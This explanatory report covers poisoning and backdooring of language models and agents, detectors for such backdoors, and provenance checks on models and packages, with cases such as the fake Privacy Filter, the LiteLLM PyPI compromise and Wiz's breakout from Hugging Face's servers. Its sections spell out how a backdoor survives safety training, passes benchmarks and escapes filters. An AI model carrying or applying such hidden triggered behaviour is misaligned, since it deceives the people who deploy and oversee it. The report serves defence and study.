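A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Most of that text comes from general crawls of the web. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, investigated whether an attacker could reach the rest by posting comments. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data:

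0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first number is the share of crawled pages that have comments, the second is the share of comments that remain after text extraction, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the filters for format, language and quality. Advertisements are useless to an attacker because the crawler saves each page before they load.

The researchers simulated the comments and posted nothing on live sites. Some sites block automated posting in ways the simulation could not detect, and other developers may filter their data differently from Dolma 3. The figure is therefore a rough estimate for the Dolma 3 pipeline only.

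### Number of documents or share of the data?

What an attacker has to spend depends on how much poison a backdoor needs. Suppose it needs a fixed share *r* of the training text. If the text is *D* tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes) and a poisoned document averages *L* tokens, the attacker must plant

*N* = *rD* / *L* documents.

Developers train larger models on more text. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, an attacker needs no more of them for a larger model and has more places to plant them. Larger models would be harder to backdoor if the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, since even 0.1% of it is a huge amount of text.

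In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which are mostly its weights. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, including repeat runs and runs with more or less text than usual, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

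The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

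The table compares the two rules for these models, using the researchers' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The 0.1% share comes from an earlier study of pretraining poisoning.

| Parameters | Usual amount of training text | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.1% | Share of the text in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
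| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker using web comments would have to try about 120 million pages to get 155,000 documents into the training data, but about 190,000 pages to get 250 in. Most of those 190,000 pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

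The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's strength depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, though, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading commercial models. The experiment also ended before the safety training that a commercial model would receive.

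### Harder behaviour needs more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried an attack that would be more useful to an attacker. They wanted an AI agent that operates a computer through typed commands to download and run the attacker's program whenever it encountered a rare string of characters. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text, trained it to act as an agent using only clean data, and ran each test prompt 32 times.

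The agent produced the malicious command at least once on 1.4% of the prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, and on 20% with about 500,000, or 0.1% of the text. Each figure comes from one training run. The low figures are noisy, since an intermediate number of poisoned documents gave 0.8%, less than the smallest number did. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text mattered.

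Apart from planting hidden behaviour, poisoning can damage a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this damage grows with the poisoned share of the data.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing clean data into a poisoned dataset can bring out the hidden behaviour instead of weakening it. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that contained nothing but numbers, so the data held no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German but never answered anyone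 else in German.

The proposed explanation is a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so their effects can't be separated, and training tends to link German to the task. This doesn't affect ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so training links German to the name instead, which can come up in any conversation.

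The trick with numbers probably requires the list-writing model and the trained model to start from the same weights. But the researchers saw the same strengthening with outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Google's small Gemma model rarely wrote like a 19th-century author after fine-tuning on 600 of these examples. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 77% when the user was Michael. With only 100 outdated examples, the rate was 7.7%, so a backdoor still needs a minimum amount of poisoned data.

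This means that testing a dataset by itself before use can miss a backdoor. The insurer could fine-tune a test model on a suspicious collection of claims, see nothing wrong, and still introduce a backdoor when it trains on that collection combined with its own clean claims.

### Models and adapters that arrive backdoored

A publisher can plant a backdoor more easily than an outsider can, because the publisher controls all of the training and can keep trying until the backdoor works. Adapters suit this attack because they are small and people share them freely. Most use LoRA, which stores the changes to a model's weights compactly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and that users often merge them into a model after little more than a quick try. It also reports that poisoning the training data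 reliably produced backdoors in such adapters.

A small amount of poisoned data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack on the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those examples made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the attack's trigger, while it still refused nearly all harmful requests without it.

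Merging does not reliably remove a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which a fused adapter kept both its backdoor and its normal task performance. An attacker could therefore fuse a backdoor into an adapter that people already want and republish the result. The insurer would see only the finished file. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that a user then has to check the adapter itself.

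Backdoors can have triggers other than a strange word. *Lethe* (2025) lists some that require several words in different parts of a prompt, and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. A backdoor in the claims agent might respond to any claim about a certain kind of accident. Hu and colleagues also used file paths containing a particular company's name as triggers. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker does not have to plant anything once the agent is in use.

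### How a backdoored model passes its tests

Researchers usually describe a backdoor with two percentages. The attack success rate is the percentage of inputs with the trigger that make the model do what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the percentage of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. An attacker wants both to be high, because people won't use a model that works badly on ordinary inputs.

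An ordinary benchmark measures only performance without the trigger. If the insurer tests an adapter on 10,000 old claims and none contains the attacker's phrase, the test can't show what the phrase does. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks.

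Attack success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. Hu and colleagues' best figure, 92.7% with the company paths, is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, an agent that obeyed the trigger on only about 8% of attempts would reach that figure. They count this way because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

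### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback on which answers are better, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which made the bad behaviour harder to provoke by accident.

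Those researchers added the backdoors after pretraining. Hu and colleagues showed that poison in the pretraining web text can also survive later training. With the company paths as the trigger, the attack's success rate on their largest agent was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The final rate was lower in smaller models, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for 0.6 billion.

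The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. Sample conversations that demonstrated the attack produced a final success rate of only 3.2% on the largest agent. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way, but not something the model has learned as a fact. Poison written in ordinary prose is also harder for a data filter to spot.

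The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, stopped working after clean preference training, even though both studies took their preferences from the same public safety dataset. This is probably because the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which the safety examples train against. Those examples have little to do with running commands on a computer. The two studies also used different models and introduced the poison in different ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

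Further training can weaken an attack without removing it. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on mathematical reasoning weakened an attack on a 3-billion-parameter model, but the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time and the model's reasoning got worse. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker who takes part in training a shared model. When the attacker added a backdoor gradually, it worked up to 94% of the time before safety training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker added it all at once at the start.

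It is also unclear whether larger models are at greater risk. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. But the brand poison had no trigger and shifted a mild preference, and the largest model Graf and colleagues tested had only 1.3 billion parameters. Neither study shows what would happen in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

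So the insurer cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove hidden behaviour from a downloaded model. Fine-tuning might even set it off. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on a backdoor that activates when the model is fine-tuned.

### What the undetectability theorem assumes

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

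In the black-box case, the tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. The attacker can take any model and add a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model then gives the attacker's answer to inputs with a valid signature and its normal answer to all others. The tester would have to forge a signature to notice a difference.

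In the white-box case, the tester has the model's weights, design and training data, and still cannot find the backdoor. This stronger result applies only to particular methods that learn from random features. Such a method generates many random functions of the input and learns how much weight to give each one. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data but tampers with the random choices. The tester cannot tell these choices from untampered ones without solving one of the hard problems.

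### What detectors can find

Practical detectors look for traces that ordinary training leaves behind. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text. It lets the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for pieces of poisoned examples. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

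*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

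The approach also depends on the trigger appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when the paper compared how the suspect model and a second model processed each one. It would not have set off the backdoor, but an investigator could have used it to narrow the search for the trigger.

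Other detectors examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used a formula to rank every token in the vocabulary by how likely it was to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both models tested were small, at about 360 million parameters each. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the formula, as an attacker who knew the detection rule could do. In each one, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but it no longer ranked first overall.

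A detector has less to search in an adapter than in a full model. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters for image generators and found 96.55% of the backdoored ones, but it also flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. If one adapter in a thousand were backdoored, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. For language models, *LoRA-Patch* (2026) tracks the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing requests. Five backdoored adapters disturbed this pattern much more than a clean one did, but one clean adapter is too few to show how much harmless adapters vary. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that was first tried on three backdoored models and five clean ones. It labelled the clean models "suspicious".

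A monitor can also track a model's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), this method separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers, which a user would not. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers could tell when backdoored models were about to misbehave, even when the classifiers' training gave no hint of the trigger. So a user may be able to detect an active backdoor without knowing its trigger. These results, too, come from backdoors that researchers made for study.

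### Why the theorem leaves room for detection

The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that ordinary poisoning produces them. The signature backdoor responds only to a valid signature, and the check for that signature is protected from discovery only if people cannot look inside the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. The white-box proof requires random functions to stay fixed during training, so it does not apply to language models trained the usual way, which adjusts all the weights.

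Backdoors created through ordinary training are also easier to detect. The model may memorise the poisoned text, and its weights may shift in recognisable ways. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, far too many to test, but a search may only need to find a phrase close to the trigger.

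The theorem rules out a test that could certify every possible model as free of backdoors. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect, but that evidence is weaker if the attacker has studied the scanner.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from observing what a backdoored agent does. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, since the agent must eventually issue the malicious command whatever the trigger was. The insurer could require a person to approve every payment above a certain sum, which would limit the harm from both a backdoored model and an honest mistake. This works less well when the decision itself is the harm, as with an unfair rejection that looks like any other.

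### Laboratory attacks and real cases

Every success rate in these studies comes from a model that someone backdoored for research. Researchers have tested the stages of a public-data poisoning attack separately. Carlini and colleagues bought real domains but served no poisoned data from them. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Hu and colleagues carried poison from pretraining through to a working agent, but they put the documents into the training data themselves. These experiments make a complete attack plausible, but they don't show that anyone has carried one out on a commercial model.

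Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then begun serving different pictures. One domain in the smaller dataset matched, but its new owner was a speculator who displayed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, though the latest copy they checked dated from August 2022. The search covered only one way of poisoning data.

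None of the attacks through malicious Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 needed a backdoor learned in training. An attacker who wants passwords can steal them with a script and has little reason to train a backdoor. A learned backdoor is more useful to someone who wants to influence a model's decisions for a long time without being noticed.

Proving a real case would also be difficult. Models make mistakes for many reasons, so strange answers are not enough evidence. An investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it reliably changes the model's behaviour, and trace that behaviour to poisoned data or to a person who tampered with the weights. For most of the Hugging Face models in the 2026 licence audit, tracing would stop early, because the auditors could not identify any training dataset.

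## How can a user check where a model or dataset came from?

Most people choose a model by its name. On Hugging Face a name has two parts, the publisher's account and the model, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. An attacker can register a name that resembles a trusted one, or take over a trusted name that its owner has given up.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text so that software can remove it. Within weeks a copy called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Its page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but also told users to run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script printed fake training output, then called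 a function whose name suggested an integrity check. That function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, so the attacker could change the attack without touching the repository. On Windows the command installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, while on other systems it failed silently.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of them also followed an account that had uploaded six other repositories on 24 April, each with nearly the same script. A download alone did not infect anyone, because the user still had to run the script on a Windows machine. Nobody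 has published a count of victims.

### Abandoned names

In 2025 Unit 42 showed that an attacker could also take over a name that people already trusted. When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the account name and upload a model under the old model's name. Any program that requests the model by name then receives the new owner's files.

If the old owner deleted the account without transferring its models, requests fail until the attacker registers the account name, so an engineer may notice. The risk is greater if the owner first transferred the models to another account, for example after a company merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops, and the same request returns the attacker's model without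 any interruption.

Unit 42 found models with missing owners in Google's Vertex AI catalogue and in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection to them, and deployed it. On Vertex AI they reached a dedicated container with limited access. On Azure they obtained the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which gave them a foothold in the customer's environment. Google's data-science site, Kaggle, also listed vulnerable models, as did thousands of open-source projects.

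After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had gone and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it reported no fix at either and said that the underlying problem remained. If Google's scan only checks whether the owner's account exists, an attacker can get past it by registering the owner's old name before the next scan.

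### Pinning a revision and comparing a hash

Hugging Face keeps a model's earlier versions, each with a long identifier calculated from its contents. An engineer can pin a model by writing a version's identifier into her code, so that the library fetches only that version. Someone who takes over the publisher's name cannot put different files behind that identifier. Pinning a branch or a tag does not give the same protection, because the repository's owner can point either at other files.

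Pinning can stop an attack but cause an outage, because a deleted model no longer downloads. Unit 42 therefore recommends that companies keep their own copy of a model after checking it. It also recommends searching code for model names in places engineers forget, such as default settings, comments and example notebooks.

A user can check any file with a cryptographic hash, wherever the file is stored. She calculates the hash of the file she received and compares it with one that she recorded earlier or got from the publisher. It is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. But if she copies the hash from a fake model's page, the fake file will match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that a match confirms only that the file is the one the source published, and does not rule out changes made before publication.

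Hugging Face's Datasets library does not compare the checksums of downloaded files by default, so users can easily skip this check. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files, from 817 projects, that named a model with a security warning. They found no hash comparison and no check of who had made the model in the recurring patterns they extracted. Because they looked for common patterns, they could have missed an unusual check, and a company might check models before its code runs. Still, the result suggests that developers do not routinely check the models they use.

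### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects a file to an identity. The publisher's software calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. *Sentry* (2025) describes this sequence for Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, and applies it to models and datasets.

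Publishers often find it hard to keep a private key safe for years. With Sigstore, the publisher instead logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived key. A public log records the signing. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) credits this design with greatly reducing the work of managing keys.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has written a specification for signing models. As *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains, the publisher lists a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs the list. This protects the small files as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a model's weights alone and changes the code and settings published with them. A signature covering only the weights would remain valid after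 this attack.

Adoption figures for model signing are hard to find. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that companies still have to set up their own signature checks for when their servers download a model. Red Hat distributes a Kubernetes add-on that can run these checks before a workload starts.

A valid signature shows who signed a file, not whether the file is safe. The maker of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it under his own identity, and software that accepts any valid signature would accept his. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it expects. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that poisoned data has put a backdoor in it.

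### When the signed model is not the one people run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and is usually made by someone other than the original publisher. The original signature does not cover the new file, and if the converter signs it, that signature shows only who converted it. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor and sign the result.

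One way to check a quantised copy is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*).

Here *Q* is the quantised file, *T* the conversion and *W* the original weights. The recipe *θ* sets how many digits each part of the model keeps, *C* is data that helps decide which weights need more precision, and *M* covers the tokeniser, chat template and metadata. *E* is the environment, meaning the conversion software, the compiler that built it and the processor. A small rounding difference between two environments can change the stored weights, so anyone checking the file needs to know all five inputs.

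Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 had usable files. In 148 of them, outsiders could obtain the original weights and any calibration data. None recorded the full environment, although 19 stated which release of the conversion software they had used. By the researchers' standard, an outsider could verify none of the 198 from published records. For comparison, Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages bit for bit.

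That zero is partly due to the file format, since GGUF has no field for the environment. The files can often be reproduced once missing details are supplied. In four repositories with unusually good records, the researchers could not reproduce any of the common 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, they reproduced seven of eight target files on ordinary x86 processors and five of eight on ARM processors. They also found a compiler setting that made the results match on all the platforms they tested, with a quality loss of about 0.06%, but the conversion software does not use it by default.

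If the match isn't exact, the user has to decide whether the differences are innocent. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could scatter changes across up to about 0.2% of the weights without standing out from normal variation, and their statistical test did not detect a more targeted edit. Even an exact match shows only that the converter copied the original weights faithfully, including any backdoor they contained.

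### Records of how a model was built

A build record lists what went into a file and what produced it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of rules for making such records trustworthy. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, a SLSA record lists the system that did the build, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the parts it used.

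SLSA's build levels describe how hard the record is to forge. At level 1, the producer supplies a record, which may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps builds from interfering with each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. A high level does not mean that the parts used in the build were good.

For a model, the record could name the training code, the starting model and the hash of each dataset. Training does not repeat exactly, so the insurer could not confirm the record by retraining the model and would have to trust the service that signed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show how a model was trained without revealing private data, but lists this as an open problem.

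An AI bill of materials is a list of a system's models, datasets and software. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposed one early version, which would let users trace a fault in a data source to the models that used it. There are now two standard formats, CycloneDX, which has a machine-learning version called ML-BOM, and SPDX 3.0, which has sections for AI models and datasets. If the insurer had such a list for every model, it could find out in minutes whether any used a dataset that its makers had withdrawn.

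A bill of materials can list only what the publisher knows. Most models in the 2026 licence audit had no identifiable dataset, so their bills of materials would be missing the most important entry. There do not seem to be reliable figures for how many models have a bill of materials in either format. Nguyen and colleagues say the use of these bills to record security and provenance is still in its infancy.

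### Applying the checks to the insurer's model

The table shows what each check would do for the insurer's downloaded model, assuming the insurer runs the check before loading the model and refuses to load it if the check fails.

| What goes wrong | Pinned revision | Hash from a trusted source | Signature from the expected publisher | Signed build record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer picks a fake with a similar name | Misses it, because she pins the fake | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the insurer knows which builder to expect |
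| A stranger registers the publisher's abandoned name | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the insurer knows which builder to expect |
| A thief uploads a malicious new version from the publisher's account | Keeps it out until the insurer updates | Keeps it out until the insurer updates | Catches it unless the thief can also sign | Catches it unless the thief controls the build |
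| The publisher's own model contains a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May reveal a suspect dataset |

The insurer can pin a model version and record its hash on its own, but it can check a signature or a build record only if the publisher provides one.

### LiteLLM: malware from the official source

The stolen account in the third row resembles what happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. Malicious releases appeared under LiteLLM's real name on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where LiteLLM is distributed.

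Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy on its own code before each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, identify three mistakes that let the attackers in. The company had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, it ran the scans in the same environment as the steps that published releases, and it stored long-lasting publishing passwords there, where the compromised scanner could apparently read them.

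On 24 March the attackers used a stolen credential to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malware, because *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it was only in the PyPI package.

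LiteLLM says that the releases were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI also estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Forty minutes at that rate would give only 68,000 installs, so the longer figure fits the download count better. It also gives an estimate of how many installs took whatever version was newest:

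119,000 / (1,700 × 152 minutes) ≈ 46%.

PyPI puts the share at 40–50%. These are downloads, not victims.

The official LiteLLM container image was unaffected by the attack because its makers had pinned its dependencies. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, would also have kept an existing installation on the old release. But if a developer had created a new lock file during the attack, it would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every later hash check would have passed.

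A version number alone gives weaker protection than a hash. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen credential could add a new file to an old release on PyPI. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted in Willison (2026), says the index now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. He knew of no case in which an attacker had added a file to an old release.

A signature would have helped only if the attackers could not make one themselves. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key with its publishing passwords, the attackers could probably have stolen both. LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images. It is also moving to PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives an approved build service a short-lived credential for each release. PyPI can attach a signed statement of where such a release came from. A user who required that statement would have rejected a package the attackers uploaded directly.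 If the attackers had instead changed the package inside the approved build, the statement would still have been valid. SLSA's level 3 makes such tampering harder by isolating builds, but it does not prevent someone from adding malicious code to the source.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM releases and the two malicious releases of the telnyx package that followed on 27 March. But the delay helps only if someone finds the problem in time, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* argues that without a bug the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them.

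### When a flawed model has descendants

Removing a model does not remove the models that other people have already made from it, whereas PyPI could stop a bad LiteLLM release by quarantining one project. Of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues followed, 136 were the starting point for at least one other model. Together they had 419 declared descendants, with 22,963 downloads. Scanners had also flagged 43 of the descendants, about 10%.

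The other 376 may not be clean. In one family of 24 models that the researchers examined closely, most had not been scanned. The researchers could also trace only models whose makers had named the original, so the true number of descendants is probably higher. But inheritance does not explain most of the flagged models. Of the 3,765 that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. The people who made the new versions may have introduced many of the flaws, for example by saving the models as pickle files.

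Flagged models also appeared in the code of 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces and in projects that produced 185 software packages, mostly container images. A warning on the original model's page does not reach users of these Spaces, projects or packages. Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable warnings that could follow a model through its bill of materials, as projects already receive warnings about the Python packages they depend on.

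According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), a position paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues, argues that models have the same supply-chain problem as software packages and that signing and provenance records could address it. The comparison works well for tracing which models derive from which. If every derived model had a signed record containing its parent's hash, a hub could automatically find all the descendants of a bad model. The comparison works less well for training, because a buyer has to trust the record of how the model was trained.

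Most existing models have no signed record of their origin. Researchers are working on methods that infer a model's ancestry from the model itself, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls model heritage inference. These methods could help a hub find undeclared descendants of a model, though an inferred link is weaker evidence than a signed record.

### What governments ask of buyers

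The Australian Cyber Security Centre updated its supply-chain guidance on 5 March 2026. It issues the guidance jointly with agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The agencies ask buyers to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, and to require bills of materials for AI and ordinary software. They advise buyers to keep outside datasets on an isolated system until tested, use file formats that cannot run code, check hashes or signatures, and keep a register of approved model versions. They also recommend contracts that limit a supplier's use of the buyer's data for training, give the buyer a right to audit, and state who is responsible for what.

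The guidance suggests fine-tuning or pruning a model before use to reduce some poisoning attacks. This advice has less evidence behind it than the rest, and backdoors have often survived fine-tuning in experiments.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and the agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise based on its own risk assessment. A buyer can make parts of the guidance binding on a supplier by contract, as the insurer could with its cloud provider. But the insurer has no such contract with a stranger who published a free model on Hugging Face. If that publisher will not provide a signature or a list of training data, the insurer's main option is to choose another model.

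## How has one customer's upload exposed other customers' data?

Even if the insurer rejects a suspicious model, its cloud provider's other customers can still upload one. Platforms that run AI for many customers accept models, programs and datasets from anyone with an account, and often process them on the same machines. In studies published in 2024 and 2025, researchers from the security firm Wiz broke out of their own workspace at several such platforms and reached systems that also served other customers. In July 2026, intruders did the same at Hugging Face and took some customers' data.

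Most of these platforms run on Kubernetes, which groups machines, called nodes, into clusters. Containers run on the nodes in pods, and containers in the same pod share a network connection. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in records called secrets, which a program can read if its service account has permission. The attackers moved through these platforms mostly by using identities and connections that the platforms had set up for their own purposes.

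### Hugging Face in 2024: a model and an application build

Hugging Face hosts models and lets visitors try many of them in a web browser, with the model running on the company's servers. In the first of three studies from 2024, Wiz tested what a malicious model could do there. The researchers copied GPT-2, an old language model, changed its pickle file to give them remote control of the machine that loaded it, and uploaded the result as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and put warnings on dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many users still relied on the format. When the researchers sent their model a question, the server loaded the file and ran their code.

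The code ran in a pod on a cluster hosted by Amazon. The researchers could query the node's metadata service, which gave them the node's identity. They needed the cluster's name to exchange this identity for a Kubernetes token, and they found it in a tag on the machines, which the node had permission to list by default. They then used the token to list the pods in the cluster and read secrets.

Wiz says such secrets could have given access to other customers' private models. It proved that it could move through the cluster but does not report opening anyone's model. It recommended a setting that stops pods from reaching the metadata service. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems and began using Wiz's monitoring product, though Wiz does not say where Hugging Face applied the recommended setting.

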